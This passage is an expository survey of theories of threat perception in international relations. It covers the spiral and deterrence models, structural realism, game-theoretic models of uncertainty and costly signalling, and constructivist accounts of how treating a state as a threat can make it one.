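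A run of hostile steps does not show which model applies. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s until the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Although this looks like a spiral, Jervis thinks the steps mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China. Historians also disagree about whether the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763, in which Britain and France fought over their colonies, was a spiral. Patrice Higonnet argues that neither government wanted the war and that their reactions to each other magnified a trivial quarrel. Geoffrey Blainey answers that "mastery in North America" was at stake from the start, and that both sides began with small moves because each expected an easy victory.

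There is also an argument for paying less attention to motives. Jervis applies it to North Korea, which may want nuclear weapons for protection against the United States, regional influence or prestige. If it wants protection, sanctions and threats are likely to strengthen its resolve to have them. But a state that acquires nuclear weapons in order to expand may then have to be more cautious, because it has become a potential target of nuclear attack, while a state that wanted only safety may become more ambitious. Other governments most need to know how a state will act in future, and its present motives are only one guide to that.

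### Britain and Hitler

Most of the examples so far concern governments that exaggerated a danger, but in the 1930s the British government underestimated one. Jervis notes that many British leaders believed German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement. They were imagining the other side's fear, which Butterfield thought leaders could not do, and in this case it misled them. They accepted German troops in the Rhineland in 1936, and at Munich in September 1938 they agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had been seeking security, these concessions should have reduced his demands, but six months after Munich he occupied Prague.

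Opponents of appeasement often cite Hitler's case to show that Britain should have relied on deterrence. Jervis thinks the anti-appeasers were wrong too, because they failed to see that nobody could stop Hitler without a war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, who portrayed Hitler as an opportunist misled by Western acquiescence, gives almost the only account in which firmness might have deterred him. If Jervis is right, the Second World War does not fit the model named after it very well, since both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required.

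An accurate British view of Hitler would still have been valuable, since an earlier war might have been short. Jervis suspects, though, that the peace might then have been hard to manage if Germans and others still thought Hitler fairly harmless. An accurate view of his enemies would also have helped Hitler, by letting him devise tactics for fighting on better terms. Britain's misjudgment of Hitler is central to any explanation of the Munich agreement, but it does not explain why the agreement collapsed, because no British opinion of him would have changed what he wanted.

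### Judging by capabilities

Structural realists explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them and the lack of any authority above them. Because intentions are hard to read, structural realists don't rely on them. In the version associated with Mearsheimer, great powers can always do one another some harm, and none can be certain what the others intend. A government that guesses wrong may lose its independence, and nobody will come to its rescue. A prudent government therefore looks at what its rivals can do and tries to be stronger than they are.

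Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, defends the premise about uncertainty, arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions. If that is right, being a democracy or having kept its promises doesn't give a rival government enough reason to trust a state. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center applies the argument to the United States and China and concludes that they won't be able to avoid fierce competition. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues more generally that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Tang's definition would exclude many of the same rivalries, because one of the parties really was malign.

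Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan, once explained why the senator he worked for favored arming when in doubt. He said that if the Russians were aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. In the table, this would put the loss from standing firm against a security seeker close to zero. If that loss were 5 instead of 40, standing firm would be better than conceding whenever the chance of facing an aggressor exceeded about 5%, rather than about 31%. Jervis cites the remark as an example of leaders forgetting that their weapons frighten others. The Belfer Center brief, by contrast, accepts that great powers set off dangerous spirals when they build up their forces, but argues that uncertainty compels them to do so anyway.

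Realism of this kind partly supports the perception view, because both hold that a rival's real intentions do not directly affect a government's decision. It implies that the United States should respond the same way to a peaceful China as to an aggressive one with the same armed forces. Governments also act on estimates of a rival's capabilities, as the missile gap showed, and uncertainty about intentions is itself a state of mind.

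But realism is a stronger challenge to the perception view, at least as scholars such as Holsti and Boulding developed it. If prudent leaders ignore what they think of a rival's character, then Dulles's image of the Soviet leadership should have made little difference to American policy. Two secretaries of state with opposite images of Moscow should have acted alike if they counted the same number of Soviet missiles. Policy would depend on the balance of power, which leaders can measure better than motives, and perceptions would matter mainly when leaders misjudged that balance.

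Governments do not seem to ignore intentions to this extent. American planners worry much more about North Korea's nuclear weapons than about Britain's, although Britain has more of them. A realist can reply that the theory is about great powers and neither country is one. The end of the Cold War is a stronger counterexample. Western fear of the Soviet Union fell sharply in the late 1980s, while it still had thousands of nuclear warheads that could reach the United States, and Gorbachev's conduct was an obvious reason. Realists answer that Soviet economic power was declining at the same time, so capabilities were changing too. This decline may explain why Gorbachev sought a settlement, but it explains less well why Western governments felt safer before most of the warheads were gone.

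## The case that uncertainty, not error, drives conflict

Structural realists hold that doubt about a rival's intentions forces great powers to compete. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, ask how much doubt it takes. If a government gives each of 100 rivals it cannot tell apart a 20% chance of being an aggressor, and 20 of them are, its estimate is accurate, even though it suspected 80 states that would have left it alone. Several game theorists argue that this kind of doubt can lead to a war that neither side wants, even without bias or carelessness. Like the perception view, their argument is mainly about what explains decisions, but it does not require anyone's beliefs to be false.

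### The householder and the burglar

The standard illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would rather let him. One of them may still shoot. The burglar, for example, may think the householder wants to shoot him, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot.

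Even a householder who was certain that the burglar only wanted to leave would have a reason to fire if he expected the burglar to fire out of fear. He would be acting on a second-order belief, a belief about the burglar's fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) thought two nuclear powers could be in the same position. If striking first carried an advantage, a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself might grow as each side reasoned that "he thinks we think he'll attack". Schelling asked whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their predicament, or only to people who panic.

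### How much doubt is too much

Suppose that two states must each decide, at the same moment, whether to attack or hold back. A security seeker values the four possible results as follows:

| | The rival holds back | The rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It attacks | 2 | 1 |

It likes peace best. But if war is coming, it would rather strike than wait.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival attacks. On average, holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) and attacking is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*, so holding back is at least as good when *p* is 1/2 or less. Aggressors always attack, so if 20% of rivals are aggressors and every security seeker holds back, the chance of attack is 20%. Holding back is then worth 2.4 and attacking 1.8, so a security seeker holds back.

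If a share *r* of security seekers attack because they wrongly believe that their rivals are about to, the chance of attack becomes 0.2 + 0.8*r*. If a quarter of them do this, the chance is 40%, and a well-informed security seeker still does slightly better by holding back. If half do, the chance is 60%, and attacking is worth 1.4 against 1.2 for holding back. Once *r* exceeds 0.375, the chance of attack exceeds 50%, and even security seekers who know exactly how many aggressors there are will attack.

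One side's false fear is a real danger to the other. A police officer who mistakes a toy gun for a real one endangers the person holding it. A frightened state with an army is likewise an actual threat, and its neighbour would be wrong to ignore it just because the frightened state only wants to be safe.

This holds even if there are no aggressors. The chance of attack is then *r*. A well-informed state knows what the others want but is unsure what they believe, and it attacks once more than half of them are frightened.

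Doubt alone can cause war, though the example so far has required some states to be wrong. Suppose a state caught unprepared loses its independence, and its payoff is −4 rather than 0. Holding back is then the better choice only if *p* is below 1/6, rather than 1/2. If 20% of rivals are aggressors, holding back is worth 1.6 and attacking 1.8, so two security seekers will go to war even if both estimate the odds accurately.

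Expectations can also cause conflict. With the original payoffs, holding back is the best choice if other security seekers hold back, but attacking is the best choice if they attack. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are therefore both stable, and the share of aggressors doesn't determine which one occurs. This result depends on the payoffs. If attacking were the best choice whatever the rival did, beliefs about the rival would make no difference.

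### How fear compounds

Schelling's game has the same structure, with the payoffs rescaled to 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. He gave each side a fixed probability of attacking when it had no good reason to, which could represent irrationality, an accident or a preference for war that others had not recognised. He expected each side's suspicion to increase the other's, but it didn't. If both probabilities are below one half, both sides hold back, and worrying about the other's worry does not make an attack more likely. If one side's probability is 0.6 and the other's is 0, both attack, because the reliable side strikes to forestall the unreliable one, which expects this and so attacks too.

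That result assumes that both sides know the two probabilities and that each knows the other knows them. Schelling made this assumption because he could not calculate anything without it. Otherwise, a player would have to make a separate, unrelated guess at every level of "he thinks I think".

He could produce a gradual spiral only by changing how the players behave. If the householder shoots from nervousness rather than calculation, each man's fear makes the other more frightened and a shot more likely. Governments face a less emotional version of this problem with their warning systems, which can mistake a seagull for a bomber or the reverse. A government that fears attack more will accept weaker evidence that one has begun. This makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm, so the other side has more to fear and also accepts weaker evidence.

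Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1% plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then settle at 2%. If each side instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10%, and if it adds all of it, they never settle. Schelling showed that both sides could gain by making their systems less sensitive, though neither would gain by doing so alone. He also suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system, since a false alarm there would endanger both. On this view, it is worth reducing a rival's chance of being frightened by mistake.

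*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) is a later model of a spiral between fully rational leaders. It drops the assumption that the two leaders know the odds of attack in advance. Each leader knows his own cost of aggression but not the other's. If both hold back, each gets zero. A leader who attacks bears his private cost and gains a bonus if the other held back, while a leader who holds back and is attacked suffers a loss larger than that bonus.

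Suppose a leader gains a bonus of 9 by attacking someone who holds back and loses 100 if he is attacked while holding back. Leaders' private costs of attacking are spread evenly between 0 and 90. Those with costs below 9, a tenth of the total, attack whatever they expect. The rest would prefer peace if they could be sure of it. But a leader with a cost of 15 knows he faces at least a 10% chance of attack. At that chance, his expected loss is 10 if he holds back and 15 − 0.9 × 9, or 6.9, if he attacks. So he attacks, as does every leader with a cost below 18.1. Now about 20% will attack, which leads those with costs up to about 27 to attack too, and so on. After nine rounds of this reasoning every leader attacks, although 90% of them would have preferred peace.

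The spiral stops if some leaders find war so costly that they would never attack. If the costs run up to 182 instead of 90, almost half of the leaders are of this kind. About 5% of leaders then attack from greed, and fear raises the total to only about 10%. Leaders therefore have much less to fear when they believe that many of their possible opponents would never attack, even if they cannot tell which ones.

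### Why arming frightens a fair-minded rival

Jervis and Butterfield blamed spirals largely on leaders who could not imagine that anyone feared them. The political scientist Andrew Kydd found that spirals can occur without this failure. His *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) describes an arms race between two states, each of which may be a security seeker or greedy. Each has private intelligence about the other that is right more often than wrong, so security seekers may be either trusting or fearful. Each state is therefore unsure of the other's aims and of whether the other fears it. Kydd also assumes that striking first carries an advantage, since security seekers would otherwise have no reason to fight each other.

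His main result is that it is rational for a state to become more afraid when the other side builds up its military. Suppose that 20% of states are aggressors, that all of them arm, and that half of the security seekers arm out of fear. Out of every 100 states, 60 arm, and 20 of those are aggressors. A government that sees its neighbour arm should therefore raise its estimate that the neighbour is an aggressor from 20% to 33%, even after fully allowing for the neighbour's possible fear. If the neighbour does not arm, the estimate should fall to zero.

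The estimate changes only because some trusting security seekers do not arm. If every state armed, seeing a neighbour arm would provide no information and the estimate would stay at 20%. Kydd also found that weak states, and states for which arms races and wars are very expensive, are especially likely to show that they are peaceful by not building arms.

In his 2005 book on trust, Kydd wrote that wars between two security seekers, or "tragic spirals", are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. Suppose again that 20% of states are aggressors, and that war follows whenever a pair includes an aggressor or either side mistakes the other for one. Among 100 pairs, 36 include an aggressor. If each side reads the other correctly 90% of the time, about 12 of the remaining 64 pairs also fight, so a quarter of all wars are between security seekers.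 If each side reads the other correctly 99% of the time, only about one of the 64 pairs fights, and that share falls to 3%.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) dispute this prediction for states that meet repeatedly, and distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. *Mistrust* is doubt about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. *Misperception*, used more narrowly than usual, is an imperfect view of what the adversary did. *Misunderstanding* is doubt about what the adversary saw or how far it now trusts you.

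Mistrust alone gives the kind of limit worked out above. Acemoglu and Wolitzky write it as (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*), where *g* is the payoff for attacking a state that holds back and *l* is the loss from holding back under attack, on a scale where peace is 1 and war is 0. On that scale, the example's *g* and *l* are both 1/2, so the limit is again 1/2. The mathematics is the same whether the level of mistrust is the true frequency of aggressors or only what the other side believes, whatever the reason, as long as both sides know that level.

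Peace in this model requires trust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that the northern state is a security seeker, but the north thinks there is a 60% chance that the south is an aggressor. The north will attack. Even if the south wants only peace, it foresees the attack and attacks too. A state therefore gains little by proving its good intentions unless its rival can do the same.

Taking turns can help. If the south sees the north hold back before making its own choice, the north gets 0 against an aggressor and 3 against a security seeker. If the north attacks first, the south retaliates and the north gets 1. The north will therefore hold back if the chance of facing an aggressor is below 2/3, compared with 1/2 when both move together. The advantage shrinks if the south sometimes mistakes restraint for an attack. With a 10% chance of this mistake, the limit falls to 63%, and once the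 chance passes one third, taking turns makes peace harder to reach than moving together.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then have the two states interact repeatedly, taking turns to move first and caring only about the current round. If both sides can see when a misperception occurs, two security seekers eventually settle into peace. A state whose restraint was mistaken for aggression knows why its rival has turned hostile, so it can excuse the hostility and keep holding back until the rival sees its conduct correctly.

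Private misperceptions are much more damaging. Suppose that each state initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is an aggressor, and that a state mistakes restraint for attack 5% of the time. In the first round the north holds back, but the south sees an attack. The south raises its estimate to 83%, because aggression is a much more likely cause than a misreading, and it attacks on its own turn.

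The north does not know that the south misread it. It sees an unprovoked attack, and even after it allows for a misreading in either round, its estimate rises to 72%, above the 65% at which it stops holding back. It then attacks, as the south expected, and neither side learns that the other wanted peace.

Real governments rarely know how the other side sees their actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House, which most Americans saw as consistent with the existing arrangement but China saw as a serious escalation. They also quote the historian Richard English on Northern Ireland, where "everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence."

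In the last variant, the conflict is between groups whose members remember only the other side's latest move, and here conflicts end. After enough time, people realise that a long quarrel could easily have started by accident and is therefore weak evidence about the other group, so someone tries holding back. With the numbers above, this happens every third round.

If the rate of misreadings falls from 5% to 1%, the share of rounds that peaceful groups spend in conflict falls only from about 10% to about 7%, and it levels off at around 6% however rare misreadings become. When misreadings are rarer, a hostile act is much better evidence of real hostility, so the groups wait 14 rounds instead of three before trying peace again. This is why Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree with Kydd, although they accept his prediction for states that meet once. The result depends on short memories. Governments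 with archives and long-serving diplomats may do better, but they may also be better at remembering grievances.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern to Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars between 1851 and 1902, kept the peace for about four decades, and then fought again until they agreed to share power in 1957. Hard-line leaders negotiated that agreement, which suggests that the parties' aims had not become less hostile. But the Conservatives also feared that the Liberals' growing popularity would shut them out of power permanently. That fear may have been justified, and if so, accident played a smaller part in the renewed war than the model implies.

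### How a costly signal works

If uncertainty causes conflict, a security seeker needs a way to show that it is one. Saying so is not enough, because an aggressor can say the same. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) concludes that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. The signal must therefore be a step whose risks a security seeker can bear but an aggressor cannot or will not.

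*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out Kydd's version in two rounds, with the important dispute in the second. Its payoffs are those in the table above minus 1, so war is worth 0. A security seeker gets 2 from shared restraint, 1 from taking advantage of the other side's restraint, and −1 when the other side takes advantage of the security seeker's restraint. An aggressor gets 1 from shared restraint and 2 from taking advantage of the other side's restraint, and its other payoffs are the same.

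Suppose each side thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is a security seeker. With one dispute and no signal, holding back is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 = −0.4 and attacking is worth 0.2, so everyone attacks.

Now let a smaller dispute come first, perhaps over a minor border post. A state that holds back there may convince its rival that it is peaceful. If both are security seekers and both hold back, they can cooperate in the main dispute. If either one grabs the post, they fight over the main issue. An aggressor who holds back hopes to win the rival's trust and betray it later. The table gives the expected total over both disputes, when each state takes restraint as proof of peaceful aims and expects only security seekers to show it:

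| Size of the first dispute, relative to the second | Security seeker: hold back / grab | Aggressor: hold back / grab |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.04 |
| One half | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| Equal | 0.00 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 |

When the first dispute is tiny, even an aggressor holds back, because the chance to cheat later is worth more than what it could take now, so restraint doesn't show which type a state is. When the first dispute is as large as the second, even a security seeker is afraid to hold back. Between these extremes, security seekers hold back and aggressors take what they can, so each state's conduct shows which type it is.

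Signals of restraint separate security seekers from aggressors because an aggressor always gives up more by showing restraint. Both lose the same amount if the other side takes advantage of them, but an aggressor also gives up what it could have gained by taking advantage itself. Kydd concluded that security seekers can find suitable signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", provided they start with something small enough.

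The range of suitable stakes can be very narrow, however. At 20% trust, the first dispute must be worth between 40% and 67% of the second. At 10% trust, it must be worth between 20% and 25%. States can rarely choose the size of their disputes so precisely, and they may disagree about what an island or a missile is worth. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer and Rosato object more broadly that concessions safe enough for a frightened state to make are also small enough for an aggressor to imitate. Kydd's model shows that exceptions are possible, but not how often a suitable concession is available. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory version, players cooperated less often than the model implies.

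The signal can also fail. If trust is fairly high and the first dispute is small, aggressors and security seekers both hold back, and the aggressors then exploit the trust gained. Mutual hostility in both rounds also remains a stable outcome at every level of trust. Kydd sets that outcome aside because he thinks it unrealistic that states with enough trust in each other would choose the worse of two stable outcomes.

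Yoder and Haynes list conduct that could serve as a signal, including cutting military spending, passing up easy chances to expand and investing in weapons mainly useful for defence. Kydd's main historical case is Gorbachev, whose withdrawal of Soviet forces from Afghanistan and eastern Europe gave up positions that an expansionist government would have wanted to keep. The withdrawal was also much harder to fake than a speech about peace.

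*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) adds costly reassurance to a repeated model with short memories, like Acemoglu and Wolitzky's. In this model, peaceful states offer reassurance only after privately seeing something alarming, and only when the cost is neither very low nor very high. Even a small chance that these private exchanges will leak can change the result, because the two sides then acquire a public reputation that may keep them in lasting peace or conflict.

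### Talk and provocation

Game theorists call a message that costs nothing to send "cheap talk", and its record is poor. In a 1907 interview with the *Daily Telegraph*, the German Kaiser claimed that Germany was building its navy for use against the Japanese, which only worsened relations with Britain. Such assurances are also suspect in theory. In the model with private costs of war, every leader, including one who intends to attack, wants the other to hold back, so every leader seems to have a reason to send the same reassuring message.

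Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found that cheap talk can almost eliminate the spiral if natural aggressors are rare. In their solution, each leader first says either "hawk" or "dove". The most peaceful leaders say "dove", and so do the most aggressive, who hope to catch the other side off guard. Leaders in between, who lose fairly little by attacking, say "hawk" because they badly want to know what the other side will do, and an aggressive message gets a clear answer. If both say "hawk", both hold back, since neither can be a natural aggressor. If only one does, both attack.

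When both say "dove", each knows that the other is either very peaceful or very aggressive. Leaders in between, who would have been the next to take fright, do not say "dove", and this stops fear from spreading. If true aggressors are rare enough, the peaceful leaders will risk holding back, and peace becomes almost certain. It is hard to imagine real leaders following such a code, but the result does show that talk alone can convey information when leaders want to match each other's choices as well as to deceive.

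Talk can also be used to start a war. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist within one country who benefits from conflict and knows how his leader will react. When that leader is undecided between peace and war, the extremist makes a public provocation that alarms the rival and leads both sides to attack. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped set off the second Palestinian uprising.

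Both leaders know exactly what the extremist wants, but neither can safely ignore his provocation, because each expects the other to react and would risk meeting an attack unprepared. The extremist does harm even by staying quiet, because his silence may mean that his leader is already too aggressive to need encouragement.

### Doubt that keeps the peace

If uncertainty drives conflict, one might expect more information to reduce it, as arms inspections usually do. Baliga and Sjöström describe an exception, in which a weak state faces a strong one that may be either fearful or greedy. A fearful power attacks if it thinks the weak state probably has dangerous weapons, while a greedy one attacks if it thinks the weak state probably does not.

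Suppose a weak state faces a greedy power, which backs off once it sees at least a 30% chance that the state has weapons of mass destruction, and a fearful power, which attacks only when that chance reaches 60%. A weapons programme with a 40% chance of success then deters the greedy power without provoking the fearful one, as long as the result stays completely secret. If inspectors revealed the truth, the fearful power would attack a state that had the weapons, and the greedy power would attack one that did not. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Saddam Hussein may have had such a reason for concealing that he had no such weapons in the late 1990s.

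The argument holds only if the greedy power backs off at a lower level of suspicion than the one at which the fearful power attacks. If the fearful power attacks at 30% and the greedy one backs off only at 60%, any programme large enough to deter the greedy power will also provoke the fearful one. A weak government that relies on secrecy is therefore betting on how frightened its rival is, which the rival has good reason to hide.

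## The case that treating a state as a threat helps make it one

Game theorists usually take each state's aims as given and ask what its rivals can learn about them. Constructivists, a school of international relations scholars that became prominent in the 1990s, reply that states partly form their aims by dealing with one another. If so, nobody can cleanly separate perceived threat from actual threat, because a government's response to an imagined danger may help create it. This claim is mainly about outcomes, meaning how dangerous a rival becomes, but it also implies that a government may need to change its own conduct.

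### Five weapons and five hundred

The best-known example comes from Alexander Wendt's *Constructing International Politics* (1995), which observes that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not. Wendt held that friendship and enmity consist of shared understandings. Finnemore and Wendt's *When “Old” Constructivism Was New* adds that such ideas constitute a threat rather than cause it. The friendship is part of what makes the British weapons unthreatening, not something that acts on them and disables them.

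Singer's formula gives the same result without any theory of shared meaning. Suppose the chance of a British attack on the United States is one in a million and the chance of a North Korean attack is one in a thousand. The British threat is then 500 × 0.000001 = 0.0005, and the North Korean threat is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005, ten times as great. The example is a problem for theories based only on capabilities, but not for analysts who already multiply by intent. Constructivists add that the two chances differ because of how the states have treated each other.

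### What strangers learn from each other

Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, imagines two states meeting for the first time. Neither wants conquest, and neither has any reason yet to fear the other. One makes a gesture, such as advancing or laying down its arms. The other guesses what this means from what it can see, including the numbers involved and any damage done, and from what it would itself mean by the same gesture. Then it responds, the first state interprets the response, and each exchange gives both a firmer idea of what to expect. The two become enemies if the gestures keep looking hostile, but they can learn to trust each other if each keeps showing regard for the other's safety.

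Wendt argues that if visitors came from another planet, we would not assume an attack before they had done anything. If they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would fight. If a single ship came and its crew seemed to say they came in peace, we would stay alert but probably try to reassure them.

A realist would say that a state which might not survive a mistake should assume the worst. Wendt answers that nobody could live in a society that way, and that people sensibly act on what is probable rather than on everything that is possible. Copeland (2000), in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, objects that Wendt neglects how uncertainty affects states' behaviour. In the game of attacking or holding back, when the payoff for being caught unprepared was −4, the highest tolerable chance of attack was 1/6. A payoff of −10 lowers it to 1/12. A friendly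 gesture that reduced the chance to 10% would be enough in the first case but not in the second. When a single mistake would be disastrous, states that don't know each other may therefore never interact enough to learn that they had nothing to fear.

### How a false belief comes true

The sociologist Robert Merton named the general mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He started from the Thomas dictum, which holds that what people define as real has real consequences. He then described a false belief that prompts "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". His main example is a sound bank that fails in 1932 because its depositors hear a rumour that it is failing.

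Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has 40 in cash and 70 in good loans, which fetch only half their value in a hurried sale. If depositors withdraw 50, the bank sells loans worth 20 to raise the last 10, and the remaining 50 in loans just covers what it still owes. If they withdraw 60, it has to sell loans worth 40, which leaves 30 in loans to cover the 40 it still owes. A rumour that the bank cannot repay all its depositors is false when it begins, but becomes true once they have withdrawn more than half the money.

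Merton applied the idea to war as well. When two nations are convinced that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the preparations help to bring the war about. A false fear can make a state more dangerous in several ways, and not all of them involve a change in its aims:

1. A northern state wrongly believes that its southern neighbour is planning an attack, and it moves troops to the border.
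2. The south sees the troops and buys missiles. Its aims are the same as before, but it can now do the north more harm.
3. The south comes to expect an invasion and decides to fire first in any crisis. It would still leave the north alone if it felt safe.
4. The quarrel lasts for decades. Southern politicians win elections by promising to break up the north, and young officers grow up believing in that goal. By now the south would pursue it even if it felt safe.

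At step 3 the south's intentions have already changed, since it would now fire first, but it is still a security seeker. It becomes an aggressor only at step 4. Game theory can account for the first three steps, since even well-informed states may attack when they face frightened ones. Constructivists go further and explain the fourth. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt calls it "complex learning", in which a state comes to want different things, as opposed to "simple learning", in which it finds better ways to get what it already wants. The difference affects policy because at step 3 the north could end the danger by convincingly withdrawing its troops, but at step 4 a withdrawal might encourage an attack.

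It is hard to say how often states reach step 4. Wendt leaves this question to research and does not assume that contact always changes a state's aims. In his 1992 article, he suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union may have become predatory partly because others had victimised them, and that conciliation might in principle transform such states. Britain's concessions to Hitler had no such effect, though they came after he had taken power.

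States in such a quarrel have trouble noticing their mistake. Wendt defines an enemy as a state that leaders believe denies their state's right to exist and will not willingly limit its violence. Leaders who see a rival this way tend to plan for the worst, so they discount its friendly moves and count its weapons closely. Structural realists recommend this because a rival's intentions are uncertain, but these leaders do it because they think they already know them. The north can point to the south's missiles as proof that it was right from the start. Merton called this kind of false confirmation a "reign of error".

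A stronger state's misjudgments are more likely to come true than a weaker state's. Wendt borrows political scientist Karl Deutsch's description of power as "the ability to afford not to learn". A great power can keep a mistaken view of a small neighbour for years, while the neighbour has to adapt to the treatment it receives.

### Prophecies that fail

False fears do not always come true. Wendt distinguishes real enemies from imaginary ones, or chimeras. The Nazis really threatened the existence of the Jews, but the threat they saw in the Jews was a chimera. Persecution did not make it real, and the Jews had no state or army with which to become the danger the Nazis imagined. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks under what conditions such prophecies are most likely to arise. Between states, one condition is probably that the target has the means to arm itself.

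A prophecy can also prevent its own fulfilment, and Merton called this kind a "suicidal prophecy". If a government expects an attack and its preparations deter the attacker, the prediction proves false because the government believed it. Treating a state as a threat may therefore make it more dangerous, as the spiral model implies, or less dangerous, as the deterrence model implies.

The belief that a state is a threat may also have been true from the beginning. If Tang is right that Stalin's Soviet Union was a malign state, Western hostility did not make it one. Merton's definition requires the original belief to be false, so anyone who applies it to a conflict must know something about what the rival wanted before the hostility began. Constructivists can show that perceived threat changes actual threat over time only if they can tell the two apart at the start.

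One way to test for a self-fulfilling prophecy is to change the treatment and see whether the behaviour changes. Merton had evidence of this kind from American labour unions. Many white members wanted to exclude Black workers because they regarded them as strikebreakers. But exclusion left Black workers with few jobs other than strikebreaking, and they virtually stopped doing it in industries where the unions let them in.

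The closest equivalent between states is Gorbachev's change of policy, which Wendt attributes to Gorbachev's recognition that Soviet conduct was helping to sustain the Cold War. This is a single case, however, and Soviet economic decline is a rival explanation.

*To Tango Alone* (Ford, 2020) offers cases on the other side. Ford, then an American assistant secretary of state, accepted that threat is partly social but argued that Western governments had wrongly concluded from this that they could turn rivals into partners by treating them as partners. His examples include the effort to welcome China into the community of nations and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which he thought relied on Iran becoming a different kind of state.

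The Iranian case is weak evidence, because the United States left the agreement in 2018, about two years after it took effect. Many supporters also valued it for its limits and inspections rather than for any change in Iran's character. China is a better test, since the policy lasted for decades and did not prevent a serious rivalry. Wendt's theory allows for such failures. He conceded that "one predator will best a hundred pacifists", because no world government protects the pacifists.

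### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde applied a similar idea to politics within a country. Their 1998 theory of *securitization* describes how an issue becomes a security threat. A speaker presents it as a danger to the survival of something the audience values, such as the nation. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts this claim, and the government can then take emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The theory helps explain why a government can suddenly do things that were out of the question a year earlier.

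E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* uses immigration as an example of securitization and stresses that the speaker needs social and institutional power. Suppose that the same number of migrants arrive in two similar countries. In one, people argue about housing and wages, while in the other, the president describes an invasion and the government sends soldiers to the border. Only the second country has securitized immigration. E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's view that being a security issue is "a quality, not of threats but of their handling".

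Securitization can also start the sequence between the northern and southern states. If the northern president persuades parliament that the south is a mortal danger, parliament funds more troops, and those troops frighten the south.

The political scientist Thierry Balzacq objects that talking about a typhoon does not change it. Some threats can wreck a whole political community whatever its members say about them, as when an army that nobody has warned against conquers a country. Wendt accepts a similar limit, citing the Aztec ruler Montezuma, who supposedly took the Spanish for gods, with disastrous results. Many historians now doubt that he believed this, but the Spanish conquest did not depend on what the Aztecs called it.

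Securitization theorists can reply that they are explaining how governments come to handle an issue as a matter of security, not how much harm the issue can do. This answers Balzacq's objection but narrows the theory. A country may treat a harmless neighbour as a threat and ignore a dangerous one, and we cannot tell from the theory which one is dangerous.

### Brute and institutional facts

The philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute and institutional facts helps to show how far the constructivist argument reaches. Brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, hold whether or not anyone agrees that they do, while institutional facts, such as the value of a banknote, hold only because people collectively accept them. *Is Everything Socially Constructed?* (2026) applies the distinction to world politics and argues that its entities exist because people collectively act as if they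 do. In *What Makes the World Hang Together?*, Ruggie counts bombs and bullets as brute facts, along with rivers and gravity, and sovereignty as a fact that depends on agreement.

Capabilities and intentions do not divide neatly into brute facts and institutional ones. The explosive power of a warhead is a brute fact, but an army also needs soldiers who accept their officers' authority, and that authority is an institutional fact. Finnemore and Wendt note that the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 while hardly firing a shot, although its weapons still worked.

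A leader's private aims don't depend on collective acceptance. Hitler wanted to dominate Europe whether or not British ministers recognised it. But his aims became Germany's intention only because officials and soldiers treated his orders as those of the state. A change of government can therefore suddenly change a state's intentions without changing its weapons.

People can also be wrong about institutional facts. A shopkeeper who thinks a genuine banknote is worthless is mistaken as long as everyone else accepts it. Similarly, an American president who expected a British nuclear attack would be mistaken, even though the friendship between the two countries exists only through what their people think and do. So a leader can misjudge a threat even when that threat depends on shared ideas.

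### Shared enmity and a leader's beliefs

Scholars of misperception such as Jervis generally treat a rival as having a character of its own, which leaders judge accurately or inaccurately. Wendt accepts that leaders act on their beliefs, accurate or not, but he thinks the way they treat a rival helps form its character. Similarly, someone with a toy gun whom the police keep treating as armed may eventually buy a real one.

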